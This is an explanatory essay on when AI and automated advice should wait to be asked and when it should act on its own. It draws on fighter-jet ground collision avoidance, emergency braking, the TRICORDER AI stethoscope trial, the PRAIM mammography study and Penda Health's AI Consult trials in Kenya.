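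*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern when it varied how people saw advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The presentation affected how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad, and an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. This means c and w rise and fall together in the model. In the invented example with always-shown advice, raising both by 0.1 would prevent 7 errors and cause 4.5. After the drift, it would prevent 4 and cause 27. A more persuasive display therefore reduces errors only while the AI is accurate enough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns against measuring reliance only by how often people agree with the AI, because someone who copied every answer would appear to be doing well.

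Guo and colleagues assume that the person consults the AI before every decision (q1 = q0 = 1 in the model), and they say it is difficult to conceive of reliance otherwise. This is reasonable for laboratory experiments, where the advice usually appears on every question. But under this assumption, the 60 cases in which the doctor was wrong and didn't ask count as neither reliance loss nor discrimination loss. To judge a request-only tool, researchers would need to add a third loss for failing to consult the AI when it would have helped.

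Two other accounts allow for cases without advice but leave the choice to the software. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an AI that first learns the person's decision and how confident she is in it. It then estimates how likely she is to accept a contradicting recommendation, and offers or withholds advice based on that estimate and the expected loss for the two of them together. In effect, the software sets q1 and q0. It could choose better than the doctor, who can't ask about a danger she is unaware of, but if its confidence is misplaced, it will contradict her at the wrong times.

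*When not to help* (2025) models an AI that switches its advice on or off at each step, while the person may follow or ignore it. It assumes the advice is never wrong, so a1 and a0 are zero. The left side of the break-even condition is then zero, and always showing advice can't be the worse design. Any case for withholding perfect advice must therefore rest on something outside the one-decision model, such as whether people keep paying attention over a long collaboration.

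People may also ask for advice less, or follow it more, because thinking is hard work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat reliance as a weighing of costs and benefits when a task takes mental effort. Asking takes effort too, and a busy doctor may skip it. When people have less time, q1 falls, and in some jobs it reaches zero.

### When nobody has time to ask

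With q1 at zero, the request-only error rate is h + (1 − h)q0·a0·w, which is never lower than the error rate without AI. Fighter pilots face this situation when they accidentally fly a working aircraft into the ground, often because they are disoriented or lose consciousness in a hard turn. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, written for the US Air Force's research laboratory, that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

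The F-16 has both a request-only and an automatic system for recovering from a dive. According to The Aviationist's *F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2015), a pilot can press a button to have the computer roll the aircraft upright and pull it out of the dive. This helps pilots who know that they are disoriented and can still reach the button. It doesn't help pilots who are disoriented without knowing it, since they have no reason to press the button, or pilots who have blacked out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, with another 15 to recover. For both groups, the aircraft has the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which performs a similar manoeuvre without waiting for the button.

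Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had put six manual warning systems on the F-16 without changing its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot can't act on a warning, so c is zero in that case. The systems also warned too early, so other pilots learned to ignore them or switched them off.

An automatic system avoids this problem by acting on its own judgment, which is like setting both c and w to 1. But because pilots are almost always flying safely, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more wrong takeovers than real emergencies. In another invented case, a pilot is about to hit the ground in one low pass out of 100,000, and the software wrongly takes over in one pass out of 1,000. It would take the controls by mistake about 100 times for every real emergency. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision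 Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* accordingly ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

Auto GCAS rarely overrides a good decision because it acts late. In tests, pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team designed the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so nearly all the cases left are ones in which the pilot has failed. The system also gives a warning first, and the pilot can add to the manoeuvre or disable the system. The first pilot it saved pulled seven times the force of gravity instead of the automatic five.

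Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. These counts depend on judgments about what would otherwise have happened. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in F-22s where Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, counted one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard an alert and recovered the aircraft himself, so a warning can be enough for a pilot who is conscious and has a few seconds to react. AFRL, the laboratory that helped build the system, says in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of the F-16's fatal ground crashes. In the F-16, though, the system can't move the throttle, so a recovery may fail if the engine is idling.

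The US Navy has tested a similar system, which takes over only after the pilot has missed every warning, for its older F/A-18 Hornets (NAVAIR, *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots*, 2025). It used sixteen of the test flights specifically to look for false warnings and recoveries. For light civilian aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, require the system to work without any human action, because the pilot may be incapacitated, but also to let the pilot disconnect it at once.

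Automatic emergency braking in cars rests on the same reasoning and has far better statistics, because there are so many cars. A study by carmakers and the US government combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports on 21.2 million crashes. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports that the technology cut rear-end crashes by about half. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023, according to MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*. The reduction was only 9% for frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The study did not assign cars to drivers at random, so some of the difference could reflect who buys which car.

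German insurers' data suggest why the effect is so large. In the crashes they examined, 42% of cars without the system braked before impact, compared with 68% of cars with it, according to Europa Press' *Los sistemas ADAS reducen hasta un 50% las colisiones por alcance*, a Spanish news report from September 2026. So in most of the crashes without the system, the driver never braked, and a button for requesting help would have been no use.

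Emergency braking still leaves both kinds of error. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) reports on tests of four 2026 vehicle models by the American motoring organisation AAA. All four avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, but three failed to prevent a crash when another vehicle turned into their path.

The commission error here is braking when nothing is there. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking-news article from November 2026, describes a federal investigation into 18 complaints of false braking on Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane. It also reports that the US road-safety regulator has given major carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet a stricter braking standard because the technology had progressed less than the regulator expected.

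## Do people ask when they need help?

Family doctors have more time to ask for help than a pilot in a dive, but they may still not ask. One of the best tests of what doctors do with an optional tool is TRICORDER, a British trial of an AI stethoscope. The doctor holds the device against a patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and electrical signals. Three algorithms then give separate yes-or-no answers for a weakly pumping heart (a form of heart failure), atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of a stroke) and valve disease. The AI runs only when someone uses the stethoscope, so this is a request-only design.

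In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial in 205 general practices. They assigned 96 practices, with about 702,000 patients, to receive stethoscopes and training, and 109, with about 851,000 patients, to carry on as usual. The trial's protocol, published earlier under almost the same title, let clinicians use the device at their own discretion. After 12 months, the practices with stethoscopes had diagnosed new cases of heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The trial therefore found no benefit, and the interval is compatible with an increase of at most 2%. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, adds that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either.

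Clinicians rarely used the AI stethoscope. The 972 who tried it made 12,725 examinations, about one a month each. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that five practices made 34% of the recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth, so the other 91 averaged fewer than two a week. *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, an announcement by the British Heart Foundation, which helped fund the trial, says that after 12 months 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or used it infrequently. Pillay puts the share that had stopped completely at nearly 40%. The stethoscope did not connect to the practices' record systems, so clinicians had to type in the results themselves. Asked what would most increase use, they ranked a connection to the records above extra payment.

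Kelshiker and colleagues also compared patients examined with the stethoscope to similar patients at the other practices. The examined patients were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. On this basis, Medcalf's article from the researchers' university, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, attributes the disappointing main result mostly to low use.

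The biostatistician Thomas Lumley is more cautious in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), noting that this second comparison is no longer randomised and that the researchers could link the records of only about half the examined patients. A commenter on his post quotes the paper's statement that the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease. Doctors apparently used the stethoscope when a patient already seemed to be at risk. That is sensible, but it makes the AI's contribution hard to measure, because a worried doctor might have ordered a heart scan anyway. Matching patients on their records can't fully correct for this, since the records may not capture a doctor's worry. The trial is good evidence that handing out stethoscopes did not help, but weak evidence about how much more use would have helped.

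Hinze describes a smaller study in which nobody had to choose whether to use the AI. Researchers tested both an ordinary stethoscope and an AI one on all 357 patients, who were aged 50 or over. Trained coordinators used the AI stethoscope, so the patients' own doctors did not have to. It detected 12 of the 13 cases of valve disease, while the ordinary one detected 6, but it also raised more false alarms. Thirteen cases is very few, and several of the researchers were current or former employees of the manufacturer.

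### How often people use optional tools

Long before TRICORDER, doctors often left optional software unused. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) combined 55 studies of tools that clinicians were free to ignore. Average uptake, defined as the number of times clinicians used a tool divided by the number of times they could have used it, was 34% (95% confidence interval 23% to 47%). In studies that counted each separate occasion, it was 26%. Only about two-thirds of clinicians used the tool at all.

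These averages include both tools that clinicians had to open and tools that appeared automatically but could be dismissed, so they don't show how often clinicians asked for help. They are also probably too high, because another 388 studies would have qualified if they had reported uptake, and Kouri and colleagues expect that researchers are more likely to report it when it is good. Clinicians used a tool more when its developers had checked that the necessary patient data were available and reliable, and when the developers had dealt with other obstacles to the recommended treatment, such as its cost. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, which followed one hospital's AI tool for 18 months, describes low early use because of technical problems.

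We can learn little about safety from how often people ask for advice unless we also know which cases they asked about. In the invented example, the doctor asked for advice in 22% of cases and made 84 errors per 1,000. If she had asked equally often but chosen cases at random, she would have made 93. If she had asked in every case she would otherwise have gotten wrong, and used her remaining requests on other cases, she would have made 53. The usage log would show 22% in all three scenarios.

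### Advice on request and advice without asking

Two reviews from 2005 persuaded many people that software should prompt doctors instead of waiting for them to ask. Garg and colleagues, in the medical journal JAMA, examined 97 trials of clinician performance. Performance improved in 73% of the trials in which the system prompted clinicians automatically, and in 47% of those in which clinicians had to activate it. Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, found a larger difference in 70 randomised trials. Systems succeeded 75% of the time when they gave advice automatically, and never when clinicians had to seek it out.

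Both reviews compared separate trials of separate systems, so something other than the prompting could explain the difference. An automatic reminder that a vaccination is due, for example, might succeed mainly because giving a vaccination is easy. Later reviews disagreed. *Do computerised clinical decision support systems for prescribing change practice?* (Pearson, Moxey and colleagues, 2009) covered 56 studies of prescribing and again judged that software-initiated advice did better. But *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analysed 162 randomised trials and found that automatic advice did not predict success after adjusting for other features.

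Trials that test both versions of the same tool avoid much of this problem. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) collected 66 trials that directly compared versions of decision support. In the three that compared automatic advice with advice on request, clinicians followed recommended practice more often when the advice was automatic, by a median of 22 percentage points. This was the largest effect of any feature the review examined, though the reviewers rated their certainty in it as low. One of the trials also measured access, and clinicians looked at the advice 11 percentage points more often when it was automatic.

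Doctors can follow advice more often without their patients doing any better. Garg and colleagues found that only 7 of the 52 trials that measured patients' health showed an improvement, and Van de Velde and colleagues found that the features they studied made little or no difference to patients' health. Adherence also doesn't show whether doctors reject wrong advice, which matters for AI. In Kouri and colleagues' collection, the advice in 49 of the 55 tools was based on medical guidelines, so following it was usually right, but doctors can't assume the same of an AI model that estimates a patient's risk.

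In at least one trial, automatic advice from an AI led doctors to diagnose more patients. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* summarises this American experiment with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients, in which an AI checked electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of weak pumping. Doctors diagnosed weak pumping in 2.1% of patients when they had the AI's results and 1.6% when they did not, without ordering significantly more heart scans. Pillay contrasts this trial, EAGLE, with TRICORDER. In EAGLE, the result appeared in the ordinary electrocardiogram report and triggered an alert recommending a scan, and he says nearly all the doctors used it.

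The contrast supports automatic checks, but the trials also differed in other ways. EAGLE included only patients who were already having an electrocardiogram, whereas TRICORDER counted diagnoses among everyone registered at a practice, most of whom had no reason for a heart examination. A benefit for a few examined patients would therefore be much harder to see in TRICORDER. EAGLE also still relied on a clinician to order the electrocardiogram, so its AI could not help a patient whose doctor saw no reason for one.

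### Asking in the right cases

People may ask too rarely because they don't realise they are about to make a mistake. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener et al., 2022), people and an AI classified images, and one side could hand cases to the other. Performance improved when the AI chose which images to pass to the person, but not when the person chose which to pass to the AI. The participants could not tell which images they were likely to get wrong, although they tried to delegate sensibly and did not distrust the AI.

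He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) found in *Knowing About Knowing* that people who overestimated their own performance on reasoning questions relied on the AI too little. A tutorial helped them judge themselves more accurately, but it may have harmed people who had underestimated themselves. The experiment showed everyone the AI's advice, so it measured whether people accepted advice, not whether they asked for it. However, people who are too confident to accept advice are also unlikely to ask for it.

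The 2025 experiments on advice from generative AI found that people ask for help more when they are less confident, so the value of asking depends on whether people are less confident when they are wrong. If they are not, the gap between q1 and q0 closes and their requests are little better than random. If the people who make the most mistakes are also the most confident, the gap could even reverse. But these were laboratory tasks, and a doctor often gets clues that a participant looking at an unfamiliar picture doesn't. In TRICORDER, doctors used the stethoscope more on older and sicker patients, which suggests that they noticed some of those clues.

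### PRAIM

The best evidence on which cases professionals choose comes from breast cancer screening in Germany. In the PRAIM study, 119 radiologists at 12 sites examined the mammograms of 461,818 women (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). As usual in Germany, two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and if either found something suspicious, a group discussed whether to call her back for more tests.

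Radiologists chose for each examination whether to read it in ordinary viewing software or in a viewer with AI. The AI viewer tagged about 57% of examinations as normal in the list of cases waiting to be read. It also had an automatic check called the safety net. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Radiologists who chose the AI viewer could not control when these alerts appeared.

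The researchers counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference could be due to chance.

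The safety net alerted radiologists to some cancers they had missed. They saw 2,233 of its alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. Those cases made up about one in eight of all the cancers found in the AI group. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

The AI had also analysed the control group's images in the background and rated 3,140 of them as highly suspicious, but nobody saw an alert. If alerts had been as productive there as in the AI group, they would have helped find roughly 160 more cancers. The two groups differed, so this estimate is rough, but it gives some idea of how many cancers can be missed when an automatic check runs only inside a tool that people may leave closed.

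The groups differed because the radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some read all the examinations tagged as normal in it, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. One reason was that, for much of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, a feature that helps with difficult cases. Group discussions also went more smoothly when everyone had marked up the images in the same software. At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 59% of the examinations tagged as normal and 53% of the others. If people asked for help mainly with hard cases, the second figure would be higher than the first, but the difference reflects convenience more than overconfidence.

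This behaviour could have badly biased the comparison. If radiologists read the easy examinations with the AI and the worrying ones without it, there would be fewer cancers to find in the AI group, and the AI would seem to make radiologists worse even if it had no effect. In TRICORDER, doctors used the device on patients who already seemed ill, so the bias probably made the AI look better.

The German researchers changed their planned analysis after learning what was happening. They estimated how likely each pair of readers was to use the AI viewer for an examination, given whether the AI had tagged it as normal, and gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. Before they adjusted the results, radiologists found about 8% more cancers with AI and called back 44.5 women per 1,000, compared with 38.4 without it. After the adjustment, the increase in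 cancers was more than twice as large and the increase in callbacks disappeared.

The adjustment seems reasonable, and when the researchers replaced the AI in their analysis with an imaginary tool that had no effect, they found a difference close to zero. But the adjustment can only correct for choices that depended on information they had recorded. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software, and Roshanov and colleagues found that systems tested by their own developers were much more likely to appear successful. A trial that assigned examinations at random would give stronger evidence of how well the AI works, but it wouldn't show when radiologists choose to use it.

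### Alerts that people override

An automatic check doesn't depend on people asking for help, but they may ignore its messages. Roshanov and colleagues cite studies estimating that doctors override as many as 96% of alerts, most often because the alerts are irrelevant, not serious or repeated. They suspect that this explains their odd finding that advice was less likely to improve care when it appeared inside electronic record or ordering systems, alongside other warnings, than when it was delivered in other ways. The odds ratio was 0.37, where 1 would mean no difference.

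A high override rate isn't necessarily a sign of danger. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 52% of the safety net's alerts, but only 9% of the alerts they saw led to a diagnosis of cancer. With perfect judgment, they could have rejected 91% and still found the same 204 cancers. The danger depends on whether they rejected alerts for real cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues could not tell because a missed cancer may take two or three years to come to light. Similarly, the doctors who dismiss 96% of drug warnings may be using the system well, although the warnings take up time they could spend on patients.

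The simplest way to reduce overrides is to send fewer alerts. Vara's engineers set the safety net to react to about 1.5% of examinations. It did not alert radiologists who were already suspicious, so alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of the AI group's examinations. Radiologists took these alerts seriously, typically spending 99 seconds on an examination the AI rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on one it had neither tagged as normal nor flagged.

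It may also help to wait until the doctor has decided, as the safety net did. Pearson and colleagues found that advice given after a doctor had picked a drug improved most measured aspects of prescribing in 7 of 12 studies, compared with 12 of 26 when the advice came beforehand. That difference is too small to rely on. The evidence is somewhat better for tailoring advice to the patient. In the one trial that Van de Velde and colleagues could adjust for baseline differences between the groups, using more of the patient's data increased adherence by 6 percentage points.

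Hospitals can also make alerts harder to dismiss, but it is unclear how well this works. Roshanov and colleagues found that systems requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding advice had 11 times the odds of success, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 64. The direct comparisons that Van de Velde and colleagues collected showed little or no benefit from making doctors respond to advice.

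Making doctors explain why they reject advice can also be dangerous, since a busy doctor may accept bad advice instead. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that warned doctors against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Doctors could override the alert only by certifying that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia or by contacting the pharmacist. The alert was very effective at preventing the combination, but the researchers ended the trial early because it had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

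## What happened when Kenyan clinics replaced a request-only assistant with automatic checks?

Penda Health, a private social enterprise with 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has used an AI assistant called AI Consult. It sends the notes of the current visit, without the patient's name, to one of OpenAI's language models and shows the clinician the model's advice. In 2024 it answered only when a clinician clicked a button. In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version that checked visits in the background. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who trains for three years, spends a year under supervision, and then diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor.

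Penda had already tried decision support without AI, building reminders based on decision trees into its record system in 2019 and 2020. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a paper by staff of Penda and OpenAI, report that within a year clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the rise can't all be credited to the reminders. The reminders also covered only some common conditions, while clinical officers see everything from coughs to chest pain.

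### The button

From February 2024, clinicians saw the assistant's answers only if they clicked a button in the patient's record. They could choose several paragraphs on the whole case, a one-paragraph summary, or a treatment plan. In September, Penda added a fourth option, feedback on the clinician's notes.

Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits, but they don't say when. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found from the system's logs that use grew from 4% of visits to 47% over the first eight months. The 60% may describe a later month. Either figure is high for an optional tool, given that the British doctors in the TRICORDER trial each used their AI stethoscopes about once a month.

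Obong'o and colleagues also asked staff in interviews when they used the AI. If a case looked familiar after the first few questions, the clinician might go ahead without it. Six said they kept it for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten said they used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision they had already made. One compared it to using a calculator for one plus one, which takes longer than doing the sum in your head. Slow internet connections also put people off.

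The researchers concluded that overconfident clinicians are likely to leave a request-only tool unused, and they advised developers to look for designs that don't rely on people asking. That fits the laboratory finding that people are poor at spotting their own mistakes. But the conclusion rests on interviews, and nobody checked whether clinicians made more errors in the visits where they didn't click. If the 53% they skipped were mostly colds and sore throats, patients may have come to little harm.

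### Two audits that disagree

Early in the button version's use, Penda's own quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases, scoring each answer from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One visit had too few notes to analyse. Of the other 99 answers, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, so the team found no unsafe output.

A later and much larger review was less reassuring. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan doctors read 1,469 records from July to September 2024, during the request-only period. The doctors judged that 115 of the AI's answers (7.8%) contained actively harmful recommendations, most often an inappropriate drug, and rated 37 of these as major concerns and 78 as minor. Clinicians adopted 67 of the 115, wholly or in part. Penda's staff followed up the patients and found none who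 had come to harm.

Luck could explain only part of the gap between 0% and 7.8%. If 7.8% of answers had been harmful by the later standard, Penda's team would have had about one chance in 3,000 of finding none in 99. For major concerns alone, which made up 2.5% of answers, the chance is about 8%. So a small audit could easily have missed the serious problems, but something other than luck must explain why it found no minor ones.

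The scoring probably explains much of that. A single mark for the whole answer lets a reviewer give a 3 or a 4 to advice that is mostly good but includes one bad drug recommendation. The later reviewers answered a separate question about harm, and their definition included leaving out an important possible diagnosis. They also read only the longest type of answer, which has more room for mistakes. By September 2024 clinicians chose that type alone in only about 9% of uses, so the 7.8% may not apply to the short summaries that most of them read.

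The reviewers also disagreed about what counts as serious. One of them supplied 10 of the 37 major concerns. The researchers re-examined the major cases and found that many were judgement calls, and that in most the AI had failed to object to something already in the clinician's notes. The later review wasn't fully independent of Penda, because Penda recruited the reviewers and several Penda staff were co-authors.

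The same reviewers saw a safety concern in 37% of the notes that clinicians wrote before they clicked, and a severe or life-threatening one in 9%. The AI therefore gave harmful advice much less often than clinicians wrote unsafe plans.

Clinicians didn't take much of the good advice, though. They changed nothing in 62% of the records. Many of those notes probably needed no change, as the reviewers had no safety concern about 63% of the originals. But in 362 records the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI. The advice removed or reduced a risk in 118 records, which Agweyu and colleagues calculate as 22% of the cases where it could have helped. Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice.

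In terms of the earlier model, c would be 0.22 and w would be 0.58, which is alarming because it would mean clinicians were more than twice as likely to take bad advice as good. The 58% is probably too high, because when the AI failed to object to a clinician's mistake, she could "adopt" its advice by doing nothing, without the AI having persuaded her of anything. The researchers reported this pattern only for the major cases, so it isn't clear how much it inflates the 58%. The 22% is harder to discount, and Penda's own audit had also noted many cases in which clinicians ignored correct advice.

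### From a button to a traffic light

Penda redesigned the assistant so that clinicians would use it in more visits and follow more of its advice. Korom and colleagues attribute the first version's limited use to clinicians having to interrupt a visit to ask for advice. The second version reviews the record each time a clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves to another. These fields cover the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and drugs, so a single visit normally triggers several checks.

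Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran checks only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. In another early design, closing an alert counted as leaving a field, so it triggered a new check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another alert, and the cycle could repeat. Once clinicians were using the tool with real patients, the answers also came too slowly to be useful, so Penda rewrote the software until they took under three seconds on average.

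Each check returns one of three colours:

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What she must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell she can click for details | Nothing |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up with the reason and a suggested action | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

Without green, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was on its way. Yellow combines the two designs this case compares, because the software flags that it has a comment and the clinician decides whether to read it.

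In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, describes treating a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says the child would otherwise have gone home. This is one account from a clinician who likes the tool, but like the steroid case, it involves a danger she had no reason to ask about.

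Penda set the thresholds between colours in ordinary English, in instructions sent to the model with every check, which define each colour and give examples. If a four-year-old has a high fever and a severe headache and the notes don't mention a neurological examination, the check should return red, because the child might have meningitis. If a woman has lower abdominal pain and the notes leave out her menstrual history, it should return yellow. Notes that say "no fever" beside a temperature of 40°C should get a red.

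Penda also set the alert thresholds partly by what clinicians would tolerate. In early tests, the AI gave red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. Korom and colleagues thought these alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how clinicians took notes too drastically. Penda made the rule more lenient, accepting that some gaps would pass without a red alert so that clinicians would keep reading the remaining alerts. This is the usual compromise to limit alert fatigue.

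The clinician keeps the final say. She must acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to change anything in response. The AI doesn't order tests or prescribe anything.

### The study with OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, about half from each group. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the 108 doctors who judged the results. Those doctors read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI.

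From March, when the main study period began, clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The AI prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. Commentators at the University of California, San Francisco, caution in *Editor's Pick* that such high error rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit.

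Two doctors reading the same notes often disagreed about whether they contained an error, agreeing only modestly more often than chance would predict. Random disagreement between doctors who don't know which group they are judging tends to hide a difference between the groups, not create one. A bigger concern is that the doctors judged notes rather than patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with the AI were writing typical notes of 600 characters, against 490 for the others. The AI prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and the same decision may look more sensible when it is well documented. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

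Making the checks automatic was not enough to get clinicians to act on them. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved in both groups, even though only the first group could see the alerts. For the second group, the AI ran silently, in what Penda called shadow mode, so that researchers could see which alerts it would have shown. In that first month, treatment errors were 4% lower in the group that saw the alerts, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

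Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and sent each of them their rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Penda had also been fixing the software during the first month, when the red alerts were slow and sometimes failed to appear, so the improvement can't all be due to these efforts.

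Ranking people this way penalizes a clinician who rejects a wrong alert for good reasons as much as one who didn't read it. Pressure to clear red alerts should raise both c and w, which helps patients only if most of the alerts are right.

The study also offers some evidence about skill. At the start, clinicians with the AI got a red alert on their first check of at least one part of the record in 45% of visits. By the end, this had fallen to 35%. In the other group, where the AI's checks ran silently, the figure would have been 45% to 50% throughout. Both groups had the same software, so a change in the thresholds can't explain the difference. Korom and colleagues conclude that the alerts taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid alerts. Testing them after they lost the tool would help to distinguish these explanations, but the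 study didn't include such a test.

The benefits came with longer visits. A typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 minutes without it, and most of the extra time came in visits with many checks.

### Errors that remained

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, five about patients in the group without AI and seven about patients in the group with it. Each group had one death that the reviewers thought might have been preventable. The patient in the group without AI was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The AI was running silently and produced several red alerts calling for closer examination, but nobody could see them. The patient in the group with AI was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The AI produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but it isn't clear whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts were unreliable early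 in the study.

In three other cases with the AI, it failed to suggest anything safer, missing a misdiagnosis in a child, a drug the patient shouldn't have had in early pregnancy, and a positive test for a stomach infection. Korom and colleagues write that the AI never actively caused harm in any of the reports. That is true in that it never recommended something dangerous, but these are errors of omission.

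A green result also did not guarantee correct care. The doctors found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green, compared with 54% after yellow and 68% after red. For the choice of tests, they found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the colour. Clinicians would often have been wrong to relax after seeing green, but nobody measured whether they did.

### The randomised trial

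*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on whether patients benefited. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version. Penda employees were again among the authors, but the Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda free computing and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. This time nobody added incentives to follow the alerts.

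The researchers measured treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two members of a panel of six family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the clinician was in, and a third decided if they disagreed. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times those without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

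The trial could have detected only a very large effect. Agweyu and colleagues chose its size to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take a trial of about 139,000 people, because failures in primary care are so rare.

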